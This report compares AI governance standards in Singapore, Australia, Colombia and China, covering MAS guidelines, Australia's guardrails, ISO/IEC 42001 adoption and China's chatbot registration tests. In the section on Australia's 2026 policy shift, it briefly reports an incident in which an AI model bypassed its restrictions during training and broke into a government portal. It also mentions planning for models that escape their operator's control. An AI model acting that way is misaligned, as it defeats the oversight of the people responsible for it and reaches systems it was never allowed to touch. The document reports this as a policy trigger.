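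The first two changes made the guidelines easier to meet. MAS agreed to respondents' request to use their existing governance structures. Respondents had also asked when basic policies would be enough, and MAS's final answer seems better than its draft. A ban on typing client data into a chatbot is now enough for a firm that uses AI to proofread emails or summarise internal meetings. A small lender whose only AI is a credit-scoring model could have argued under the draft that AI was not integrated into its business, but the final text requires it to consider what happens to customers if the model is wrong. The US financial framework is less suited to this lender because it places a whole firm in one stage.

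If the lender bought its model from a supplier, it is still responsible for the model. By 7 October 2027 it should have the model in an inventory that records the approved uses, the training data and the people accountable. It should also have assessed the risk, considering the possible consequences of errors and how much autonomy the model has. MAS names credit decisions as a use that needs stricter controls, including against discriminatory outcomes. If the lender cannot reduce the risk to a level it has decided to accept, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the model.

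The expectations on testing and monitoring start a year later. During that year, a lender could complete the inventory entry for its credit model and rate the model high-risk without yet having to meet the new expectations on testing it. MAS can still question the lender under its existing powers, and a sensible lender would test the model anyway. But if the extra year was meant to give firms time to hire testers and build systems, MAS could have kept the earlier date for the uses it worries about most.

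MAS guidelines are not law, and breaking them is not an offence. But how well an institution follows them can affect MAS's overall assessment of its risk, so institutions have a strong reason to comply. In April 2026, by contrast, US regulators promised banks that departing from their new model risk guidance would not lead to supervisory criticism.

The guidelines are least settled on AI agents. In July, CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026) reported a proposal for more safety checks on agents in areas such as wealth management. MAS now plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance agents need. Firms will therefore build their inventories and risk assessments before they know what MAS will add.

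### A cheap approach that leaves most choices to companies

Singapore's market is too small for many foreign companies to redesign their AI governance around it. A separate compulsory standard might have kept some of them away, whereas the 2025 crosswalk is seven pages long and adds no new requirements. Faveri and colleagues, whose work Google's philanthropic arm funded, call this kind of deliberate overlap "regulatory interoperability" and expect it to help trade and make it easier for new firms to enter a market. MAS's draft similarly let the local branch of a foreign bank use its parent's framework for managing AI risk.

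When the 2025 crosswalk came out, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said it would make it easier for businesses to meet their AI safety obligations in both countries. That overstated the effect, because neither framework creates obligations by itself. Her claim could become true in Texas, where companies can use substantial compliance with NIST's generative AI profile as part of a legal defence. An AI Verify report might help a company there organise its evidence, though a court would still decide whether the evidence was good enough. The report would help less in the EU, where a Singaporean maker of CV-screening software gets no presumption of conformity from AI Verify or any crosswalk. The company would have to follow EN 18286 or find another way to satisfy Article 17.

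The approach also does little for people affected by bad decisions. AI Verify gives a rejected job applicant no right to an explanation or to see the test report. A rejected borrower is somewhat better off because MAS can press the bank, but the guidelines concern only the bank and MAS.

Consumer groups and trade unions could comment on the MAS draft like anyone else. But none was among the foundation's first premier members, and the MindForge consortium consisted of financial firms and other industry partners. MAS plans to draw on the same participants for a new working group on AI risk. These bodies make technical choices that are also choices about fairness, such as whether a lender should compare error rates or approval rates between age groups. In the recruitment example, whether the tool looked fair depended entirely on that choice.

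## Australia's voluntary standard and the dropped plan for mandatory guardrails

Australia wrote its voluntary AI standard partly to prepare for mandatory rules. On 5 September 2024, the federal government published ten guardrails for organisations that use AI, drawn mainly from ISO/IEC 42001, and proposed making nearly the same list compulsory for high-risk uses. It dropped the compulsory version in December 2025. By November 2026, it was planning mandatory rules again, this time for the companies that develop the most advanced models.

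### How ISO/IEC 42001 became ten guardrails

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote the *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), and the national standards body, Standards Australia, was one of several organisations that reviewed the draft. In the terms of ISO/IEC Guide 21, it is a new national text rather than an adoption of an international standard. But most of its requirements come from existing documents. Of the 83 notes to the guardrails, 66 cite ISO/IEC 42001 and seven cite the NIST AI RMF.

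The guardrails cover accountability, risk management, data and security, testing, human oversight, telling people about AI, letting them challenge its use, sharing information with suppliers and customers, record-keeping, and consulting the people affected. Most of the detail is for "deployers", because most Australian businesses use AI rather than build it.

The table shows what the department took from ISO/IEC 42001 for two of the guardrails and what it added for Australian law.

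| Guardrail | Based on ISO/IEC 42001 | Added for Australia |
|---|---|---|
| 3: data and security | Define each system's data requirements, and record where its training and test data came from | Apply the Australian Privacy Principles and the government's "Essential Eight" cybersecurity model, and consider duties to report data breaches |
| 6: telling people about AI | Set up a process for communicating with affected people, and decide how much each group needs to know | Check for disclosure duties under the Online Safety Act, and report where the Act requires it |

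Under the ISO clauses, a lender that buys a credit-scoring model would record where the training data came from. Under guardrail 3, it would also record how it had applied the Privacy Principles to the model and what it would have to report if applicants' details leaked. If the data concerned First Nations people, it would document their rights to govern how the data is used. The privacy and breach laws already applied to many companies, so these additions mainly turn a general text into a checklist for Australian compliance officers.

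Guardrail 4, on testing, is more exact than the clauses it cites. For each identified harm, an organisation should set "specific, objective and verifiable" criteria, including thresholds, and record why it chose them. In the department's fictional example, a manufacturer installs a system that warns workers of hazards. The system must detect more than 90% of hazards, fewer than 30% of its work stoppages may be unnecessary, and it must correctly interpret at least 90% of spoken commands "across different accents and dialects". The manufacturer chooses all of these thresholds. The last is ambiguous, since the system could average 90% while misinterpreting most commands from one group of workers.

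### The plan to make them compulsory

The government argued that legislation was needed because existing regulation was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. According to the department's *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), many existing laws bind the organisation that uses a system but not its developer, and they tend to apply only after someone has been harmed.

The first nine proposed mandatory guardrails had the same headings as the voluntary ones. The tenth replaced consultation with a "conformity assessment", a check that the organisation had followed the other nine. The developer, an outside assessor or a regulator would carry out the assessment before the system went on the market, periodically afterwards, and after any significant change.

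The department took much of the mandatory version from the EU's AI Act and a Canadian bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. It aligned guardrail 1, on accountability, with Article 17 of the EU Act and recommended ISO/IEC 42001 as a baseline for AI governance. The EU did not accept the ISO standard for Article 17, so an Australian company that relied on it could have satisfied guardrail 1 without meeting the EU requirement.

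The department proposed to define high-risk uses by principles, such as the danger to people's rights, health or legal position, and asked whether a list of uses would be better. Software that assesses from a CV whether someone is suitable for a job would count as high-risk, but software that fills in payroll forms probably would not. The guardrails would also cover every general-purpose model, because nobody can foresee all the uses of such a model.

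The paper offered three ways to give the guardrails legal force. The government could amend existing laws one by one, which would suit businesses and regulators that already knew those laws. But this would be slow, and some regulators might lack the money or skill to act. It would also allow checks before sale only where the law already had them, as it does for medical devices, so CV-screening software would probably escape them.

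Alternatively, a framework law could define the terms and guardrails once, but each part would take effect only when another law referred to it. The most centralised option was an AI Act with its own regulator, which could impose duties directly and fill gaps between existing laws.

### Who took part, and where they divided

A temporary group of 12 experts advised on the options from February 2024. The department's *New artificial intelligence expert group* (2024) lists mostly academics, along with the chair of Australia's AI standards committee and an authority on Indigenous intellectual property. Nobody on the list came from a technology company or a trade union. Two members had founded or co-founded the Human Technology Institute and the Gradient Institute, research organisations that also helped create the voluntary standard. Industry bodies such as the Tech Council of Australia gave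 their views on that standard, as did the consumer group Choice.

The public consultation on the mandatory guardrails lasted four weeks, until 4 October 2024, according to the government release in Scimex's *Expert Reaction*. It drew more than 300 submissions. A broader consultation in 2023 drew over 500 (HSF Kramer, 2023). One civil society submission, described in *Mandatory Guardrails*, complained that the government had allowed less than half as much time as in 2023. It also warned that a single set of guardrails for all AI would regulate some systems too heavily and others too lightly.

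In *Time-Consuming and Costly* (2024), the journalist David Swan reported that most submissions expressed urgency about regulating high-risk AI but differed mainly on how to do it. He wrote that human rights organisations, media companies and many academic institutions supported a separate AI Act. The union for journalists and artists also supported one, because it considered this the only option that would achieve the government's aims. ACCAN took a similar position on behalf of telecommunications consumers in *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*, asking for economy-wide duties that apply before AI is sold.

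The Tech Council, the software company Atlassian and the four big banks opposed a new Act. The Tech Council thought a separate regulator would be expensive and would concentrate expertise in one place when every regulator needed it. The AIIA (2024), an information technology industry group, worried that some businesses would lack the resources to comply with complex rules. The banks' objection was understandable because they already answered to financial regulators.

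Academics largely agreed with the government that existing laws and enforcement systems were not fit for purpose, as Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024) did in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. The Human Technology Institute (2024) wanted Parliament to specify enforcement in the legislation itself. It also discussed a new right to sue, which might have let a rejected job applicant, for example, act without waiting for a regulator.

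### Six practices and no new Act

On 21 October 2025 the National AI Centre, part of the same department, published a shorter voluntary text. The National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) condenses the ten guardrails into six practices and covers developers as well as deployers:

- decide who is accountable
- understand impacts and plan accordingly
- measure and manage risks
- share essential information
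- test and monitor
- maintain human control.

Data governance and record-keeping no longer have their own headings. The department's *Supporting safer AI adoption* says industry asked for clearer and simpler advice. The status of the older text is a little unclear. Allens' *Governance doesn't stand still* (2025) treats it as replaced, while the department wrote that the new guidance "evolves" it and kept it online. Mondaq's *Five Decisions That Will Define Australia's AI Future* still treated both as current in August 2026.

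The National AI Plan, released on 2 December 2025, dropped the proposal to make the guardrails mandatory. The government would instead rely on existing laws, which it promised to clarify. It would also set up a A$30 million AI Safety Institute to monitor and test AI and share its findings. The institute was still recruiting in March 2026, when *Australia's official plan for AI safety* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026) questioned whether these arrangements would be enough. By then, the government had also scrapped its plan for a permanent body of expert advisers.

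CV-screening software, one of the department's examples of high-risk AI, therefore remained subject to privacy and discrimination law, but nobody had to assess it before an employer used it.

### Mandatory rules return in 2026

The government changed course again on 15 July 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national standards for AI, which a new Office of AI in his department would draft. According to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot*, he expected to introduce legislation in early 2027. The plans covered data centres and copyright, and he asked for talks with employers and unions about AI at work.

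In June, an OpenAI model had bypassed its restrictions during training and broken into a government portal for health statistics. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). The incident therefore cannot explain the July speech. It clearly influenced the next announcement, on 10 November, when the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident and said it would legislate safety duties for "frontier AI" companies.

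These companies would have to control security throughout development, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. A new regulator would enforce these duties, with technical help from the AI Safety Institute. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet published a draft law, a start date or the threshold for which companies are covered.

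The November plan is closer to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models than to the 2024 guardrails. It would bind a company like OpenAI but not a lender that uses a credit model or an employer that uses AI to screen CVs. The wider national standards might cover those businesses, but the government has not said that they will.

### Why the government dropped the guardrails

The government's official reason for dropping the mandatory guardrails was that existing law was sufficient. Its plan, as quoted in IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*, described Australia's legal frameworks as "robust". Fifteen months earlier the government had called them unfit for purpose, and its promise to clarify them suggests that it did not think the gaps had closed. Overlap with existing law was a real concern for regulated businesses such as banks, but it was a much weaker reason to exempt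 developers from the guardrails, because many of the existing laws did not cover them.

The economic explanation has better support. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, commented on the legal options in *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024). In August 2025 it recommended pausing the guardrails until reviews had identified the gaps in existing law. The December plan largely followed that advice and put investment first. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) thought in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released* that avoiding major legal change made sense given the plan's economic aims. Johnson (2025) wrote in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* that the government had given business what it wanted, though it also met some union demands for workers to be central to the rollout of AI.

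Events abroad had also weakened the case for the guardrails. The 2024 paper relied on the EU Act, the Canadian bill and a US executive order. The Canadian bill lapsed in January 2025, President Trump revoked the order the same month, and in November the European Commission proposed delaying its own high-risk duties. An Australian Act would no longer have matched rules in most of the countries the paper had cited. The timing is only circumstantial evidence of why ministers dropped the plan.

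The change of minister is probably the weakest of the four explanations. Ed Husic, who had promoted the guardrails, left the industry portfolio in May 2025, and Tim Ayres was minister when the plan came out. But Husic had not secured a decision on the three options in the seven months after the consultation closed. Albanese was also prime minister both when the government dropped the guardrails and when it returned to mandatory rules.

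### What the voluntary text still does

Contracts are the most practical way to make the guardrails binding. For nine of the ten, the standard gives advice on dealing with suppliers, often recommending specific contract terms. A lender could require the maker of its credit model to disclose known biases, share test results and say who will monitor the model after installation. If the maker agreed to these terms and then broke them, the lender could sue. But a small lender buying from a large foreign company might not get these terms.

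Government agencies can use the same advice when they buy AI, but the standard does not require them to. A separate policy covers agencies' own use of AI and includes transparency measures. Bello y Villarino and Fraser found the results of these measures disappointing so far.

The consumer regulator and the online safety regulator, eSafety, both reviewed the draft standard, but their enforcement powers come from their own statutes. For example, eSafety registered a binding code that requires search engines to take appropriate steps to keep child abuse material out of AI-enabled results. As with other voluntary standards, a court could treat compliance with the standard as a sign of reasonable care.

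The available survey figures suggest that many firms support responsible AI without practising it. The law firm Maddocks cites the 2025 Responsible AI Index, in which 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI, but only 29% had implemented responsible practices and 12% reached the index's "Leading" category. These figures do not measure use of the standard, since a firm can test its systems carefully without having read the guardrails.

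Kimberlee Weatherall, who had served in the expert group, told Information Age in July 2026 that voluntary standards "aren't doing a lot". The government had also removed one reason to follow the standard when it dropped the planned conformity assessments in 2025. The standard had described firms' records as the foundation for those assessments. A lender that has kept such records since 2024 will have no assessment to use them for unless the 2027 legislation covers high-risk uses.

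## Countries that adopt ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged: Colombia and China

Colombia and China have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 word for word, as Australia's national standards body did seven months before Australia published its ten guardrails. Colombia has no general AI law, so the standard is little more than a voluntary certification for companies. China has binding rules for generative AI, but a domestic committee wrote the tests a service must pass to operate.

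### How widely countries have adopted it

National editions show roughly which countries have adopted the standard. Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* dates the Australian edition to February 2024. The American edition, ANSI's *INCITS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (2024)* (2024), and the Singaporean edition, Singapore Standards' *SS ISO/IEC 42001:2024* (2024), came out the same year. Spain's UNE published *Tecnología de la información. Inteligencia artificial. Sistema de gestión* (2025) in April 2025, and Japan's JSA published *情報技術－人工知能－マネジメントシステム* (2025) that August. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Information technology* lists a European edition dated 2026, which national bodies in 34 countries would have to adopt.

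The table counts the delay from 18 December 2023, when ISO and IEC published the original.

| National edition | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | February 2024 | 2 months |
| India | July 2024 | 7 months |
| China | November 2024 | 11 months |
| Spain | April 2025 | 16 months |
| Japan | August 2025 | 20 months |

The two countries that could reprint the English text were the quickest, so translation probably explains part of the delay elsewhere.

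A national edition of ISO/IEC 42001 shows only that a country has the text. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, used public information to assess how prepared 24 countries were to govern advanced AI. Two-thirds of them had relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating standards. Just over 40% had such arrangements for independent verification, and fewer than 30% had them for recognising each other's certificates, resolving disputes and enforcing rules across borders. The drop from setting standards to checking compliance is large, but the report is weak evidence about the poorest countries because only three of the 24 were low- or lower-middle-income.

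### Colombia has the standard but no AI law to attach it to

ICONTEC, Colombia's national standards body under a 1993 decree, usually has little to rewrite when it adopts an ISO management standard. For example, it declared on the first page of *Sistemas de gestión de la calidad. Fundamentos y vocabulario* (2015) that the text was identical to ISO's official Spanish translation.

A certifier can audit a company in any country against the international text of ISO/IEC 42001, whether or not that country has its own edition. Baker McKenzie's *Colombia adopts the first certifiable international standard for AI systems* (2025) therefore overstates the importance of the adoption when it tells clients that Colombian organisations can "now" certify their AI management systems. A national edition may still help a company explain the standard to a customer or a public buyer.

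Baker McKenzie does not name the committee that handled Colombia's adoption, whereas the Japanese edition opens with a list of committee members and their employers. The omission matters less than it would for a new text, because a committee adopting a standard unchanged cannot alter its substance. But if the same people decide Colombia's comments on the next international revision, it would be useful to know who employs them.

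Colombian policymakers have mostly drawn on sources other than ISO/IEC 42001. Universidad Externado's *Inteligencia Artificial en Colombia* (2025), a summary of the national AI policy, lists recommendations from the OECD and UNESCO. MinTIC, the technology ministry, based its guide to AI ethics in the public sector on work by the OECD, UNESCO, the UN and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. ISO/IEC 42001 probably supports the aims of the national policy, as Baker McKenzie says, but that does not oblige companies to adopt it.

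A general AI bill that three ministers and a group of legislators filed in July 2025 might have created such an obligation. According to the rapporteurs' explanation in Gaceta del Congreso (2025), the official gazette, the bill followed the EU's AI Act in sorting systems into four risk levels. High-risk systems, which included software for selecting staff, would have needed impact assessments and audits. The science ministry would have led a new AI authority, and the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio (SIC), which enforces data protection, competition and consumer law, would have carried out inspections. An employer with an ISO/IEC 42001 system could have reused its existing impact assessments.

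The bill lapsed on 19 June 2026 without a vote, because Congress must shelve bills it does not finish within two legislative years, according to Revista Raya's *¿Por qué el Congreso de Colombia se niega a regular los usos*. President Gustavo Petro had asked for urgent treatment, and legislators had held technical meetings with the affected sectors. A coalition, Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor (2026), had sent Congress a joint submission in March. It was the second general AI bill to lapse in about a year. Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026) reports that within a month Congress had at least three new ones, one of which largely repeats the old text.

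On 17 November 2026, without waiting for Congress, the SIC announced that it was adopting a different international text, the Ibero-American Standards on the use of personal data in AI systems. Data protection authorities from across the region had approved the standards unanimously five days earlier, and the EU had paid for the work, according to Minuto30's *Los datos públicos no se pueden usar libremente para entrenar IA*. The standards let people challenge an automated decision and demand real human involvement, and a reviewer who merely endorses the system's proposal does not count. A company that uses another firm's AI remains responsible for any data processing whose purposes and essential means it determines.

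Infobae's *Empresas en Colombia tendrán nuevas restricciones para entrenar inteligencia artificial con información* (2026) presents the criteria as new requirements for companies. Minuto30 describes them as a reference, which is more cautious and probably closer to their legal status, since the SIC's power to punish comes from existing data protection law. Even so, a lender in Bogotá has more reason to read the Ibero-American text than ISO/IEC 42001, because the SIC has adopted that text and could investigate the lender.

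### China's edition of ISO/IEC 42001

China's market regulator and national standards administration issued *GB/T 45081-2024* (2024) on 28 November 2024. The "T" in its number means the standard is recommended, so companies do not have to follow it. The only specific change from ISO/IEC 42001 listed in the foreword is a shorter title. The Chinese edition keeps the reference to ISO and IEC's AI vocabulary, although China has its own vocabulary standard.

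China approved the project for its own edition of ISO/IEC 42001 on 30 December 2022, almost a year before the international standard was finished, according to the entry *人工智能 管理体系* (2022) in the standards catalogue NDLS. A country that takes part in international drafting can plan its own edition while it is still negotiating the original.

The foreword lists 21 organisations as drafters, including Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Ant, the phone maker OPPO and a branch of a state power company. One is a certification company, which stood to gain from a standard that others would pay to be audited against. None is a consumer group or a trade union. As in Colombia, the committee's membership matters less because the committee was not free to change the text.

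The national edition appeals to Chinese exporters mainly because a management system that meets it also meets the international standard. Within China, certification does not earn a company permission to operate a chatbot.

### The tests that Chinese chatbots have to pass

The requirements that matter for chatbots come from TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity. The committee released a draft of its basic security requirements for generative AI services in October 2023, took comments for about two weeks and published the requirements in February 2024. It then sought comments on a version proposed as a national standard, which the authorities issued in April 2025 as GB/T 45654-2025.

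Short consultations are not unusual in this field. China's industry ministry took comments on its draft plan for AI standards from 17 to 31 January 2024, according to the translation of MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024). The enquiry on the EU's quality management standard lasted 12 weeks. The central cyberspace office, which oversees the registration of AI services, co-issued the final *Guidelines*, so the people who plan the standards overlap with those who enforce the rules.

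TC260's requirements set numerical thresholds, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not. In the 2024 version, a provider must not train on a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. The second limit prevents a provider from passing with a chatbot that refuses nearly everything.

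GB/T 45654-2025 is formally voluntary, like China's edition of ISO/IEC 42001. Its force comes from a 2023 regulation on generative AI, which requires services offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. Providers assess themselves against TC260's requirements, or hire an assessor, and submit the results. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, had already noted a Chinese draft standard on tests a model must pass before registration. A provider could in theory ignore the standard, but it would then have to persuade the regulator to register the service anyway.

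The pass marks make this system easier to enforce than any Western standard described so far, but their usefulness depends on what the tests measure. The first category of risk is content that violates "core socialist values", so a model can fail for political statements that would be lawful elsewhere. Another category is discrimination, including by age. The provider writes its own question bank, which gives it some room to choose easier questions. The rules cover only services offered to the public, so a bank's internal credit-scoring model does not need to pass these tests, even if it rejects too many older applicants.

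Chinese companies can still use ISO management system methods to organise this work. 全国团体标准信息平台's *人工智能通用大模型合规管理体系 指南* (2025), a compliance guide for large models from the Internet Society of China, builds on the Chinese edition of ISO 37301, a general standard on compliance management. The guide covers registration, evaluation and content security. It also relies on GB 45438-2025, a compulsory standard for labelling AI-generated content.

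### Who can afford to help write the international text

SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee behind ISO/IEC 42001, had 39 participating and 26 observing countries in August 2024, by Fort's count. Later research found 45 participating countries. Each country has one representative body and an equal vote. Fort mentions Rwanda, the Philippines and Brazil among the countries involved, so the committee includes some poorer countries. But a list of countries does not include how many experts each one sends or how many drafts those experts read.

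Staffing is probably the hardest barrier. By August 2024, SC 42 had published 31 documents and was developing 35 more. If one specialist can follow four drafts properly, a country needs nine to follow them all, and most of them need employers who will release them for the work. China found 21 organisations to work on its edition of ISO/IEC 42001, which changed only the title. Its government also aimed to take part in more than 20 international AI standards by 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily's *National Industrial Standards for AI* (2025). Colombia's AI policy lists weak technical capacity among the country's main problems, and Colombia ranked 48th of 62 countries in a 2023 index of AI capacity, according to Universidad Externado's summary.

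Fort adds that national standards bodies are generalist organizations that rely on domestic stakeholders for expertise, which makes them vulnerable to capture by industry. The risk may be greater in countries with few AI companies, where a handful of firms could shape most of the national position. Some of those firms might be local offices of multinationals that already have experts in other countries' delegations.

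Participation also requires money for experts' time and travel. Fort sees the paywall on the finished standards as another limit on sharing the benefits.

Language differences add work, because experts negotiate in English and companies in their home countries then need a translation. The 20 or so Spanish-speaking countries can share one. Foreign companies likewise need translations of Chinese texts. One vendor charges $914 for an English translation of GB/T 45081-2024, which is unnecessary because ISO sells the English original, ISO/IEC 42001. But TC260's requirements have no international original to buy instead.

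### Three groups that could write frontier safety standards

Fort wanted government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, to do more of the work on standards for those models. She compared three groups of countries that could write these standards. Responsiveness here means a group's speed, including how quickly it can revise a standard.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suggested use |
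|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 original signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including the US, EU, Japan and Singapore | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The full membership of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

The scores are Fort's judgements rather than measurements, and the legitimacy score in the second row looks too high. She defines legitimacy as the involvement of a broad range of stakeholders and the endorsement of all relevant countries, but acknowledges that talks between the US and China would mostly exclude industry, civil society and poorer countries.

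Colombia would have a seat only in the third group. Its absence from the other groups matters much more for safety thresholds, which determine how much danger people have to accept, than for standards on vocabulary or record-keeping, where it arguably matters little because Colombia adopts the finished text unchanged anyway. Fort gives the thresholds to the group that excludes both Colombia and China. She suggests that the signatories could later submit their standards to SC 42, but by then a country with two or three experts would find it difficult to reopen the main choices.

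China's registration tests support Fort's choice of subject for the second group. The United States and China would be unlikely to agree on a test bank that includes core socialist values, but both have reasons to want a plan for a model that escapes its operator's control. China could also apply an agreed standard quickly by adding it to the registration process. The United States has no equivalent process, so it would find this harder.

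The comparison is partly out of date. Several governments' institutes now test models jointly, and in February 2026 they published areas of agreement on automated evaluations. In practice, this collaboration resembles Fort's first group. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the World Internet Conference. Fort did not consider a group of that kind. If the new organization starts writing its own standards, countries such as Colombia may have to choose between two sets.

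### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Kreps and Harack's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* calls for an International AI Organization to certify countries that adopt and enforce rules for civilian AI meeting agreed minimum standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods containing AI from uncertified ones, and might also stop selling them specialised chips. The proposal is modelled on bodies that already assess countries in aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering.

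Under this scheme, Colombia's adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 would count for little, because the country has no general AI law to inspect and the SIC's new data standards cover only part of the subject. A Colombian software company with a valid ISO certificate could lose its foreign customers because Congress let a bill lapse. That would be hard on the company, but the scheme is meant to give it a strong reason to press Congress for a law.

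China has rules, tests and a regulator that uses them, so it might do well on enforcement but still fail certification if the scheme's founding countries disliked its rules. Refusing to certify China would mean banning a vast range of its products, from phones to cars, and few governments would want to bear that expense. The threat of exclusion is therefore most credible against countries like Colombia, which had the least influence over the standards. Trager and colleagues hope to give affected communities around the world a say, but they also suggest that a few major players could start the scheme, and these founders would write the first rules.

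Someone would also have to do the inspections. The World Internet Conference did a modest version of this when it assessed 24 countries, but it relied on public documents and warned readers not to treat the result as a ranking. An organisation whose decisions could close markets would need far better evidence.

### Too few people to check

Certifiers had no specific rules for auditing AI management systems until July 2025, when ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which is listed in the Chilean standards body's catalogue (INN, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, 2025). It sets requirements for certifiers, and accreditors can use it to decide which of them are competent. For the first year and a half of ISO/IEC 42001, certifiers issued certificates under general rules for auditing management systems.

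Colombia has the institutions it would need for certification. Minutes published by the trade ministry, MinCIT (2025), record that the national accreditor, ONAC, has international recognition and that ICONTEC takes part in ISO and IEC. But general recognition does not ensure that auditors understand AI. Canales TI's *Auge de Inteligencia Artificial impulsa proveedores certificados* presents the software firm Double V Partners as the first Colombian company with the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The article names a consultancy that helped the firm prepare but not the certifier, so customers who read it cannot tell whether an accredited body did the audit.

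Argentina's experience suggests that certification will grow slowly. Its standards body, IRAM, also issues certificates, and in October 2026 it certified the country's sixth company, according to Perfil's *Firma cordobesa logra hito en IA*. That company, Global Think Technology, had run 322 tests for bias and other risks on each of 91 AI models, and had included its customers' use of its products in the audit. Its chief operating officer said, correctly, that it could have started with a smaller scope. ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company set its own scope and requires none of those tests, so a competitor could earn the same certificate with much less work.

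Auditors who mainly check records also need laboratories to test the systems those records describe. An auditor sent from Madrid could confirm that a Bogotá lender tests its credit model for bias, but might not notice that the test data leave out informal workers without payslips. Finding that out requires local data and someone with the skill and authority to run the model on it.

China has more of this in place, but it is built around TC260's requirements. In Colombia, the SIC could make some use of the ISO standard without waiting for Congress, by stating which records from a certified system it would accept as evidence in a data protection case. It would need staff who could judge those records, and lenders would need a reason to produce honest ones. Until then, rejected borrowers will get more help from the Ibero-American Standards, which at least let them insist that a person reconsider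 the decision.
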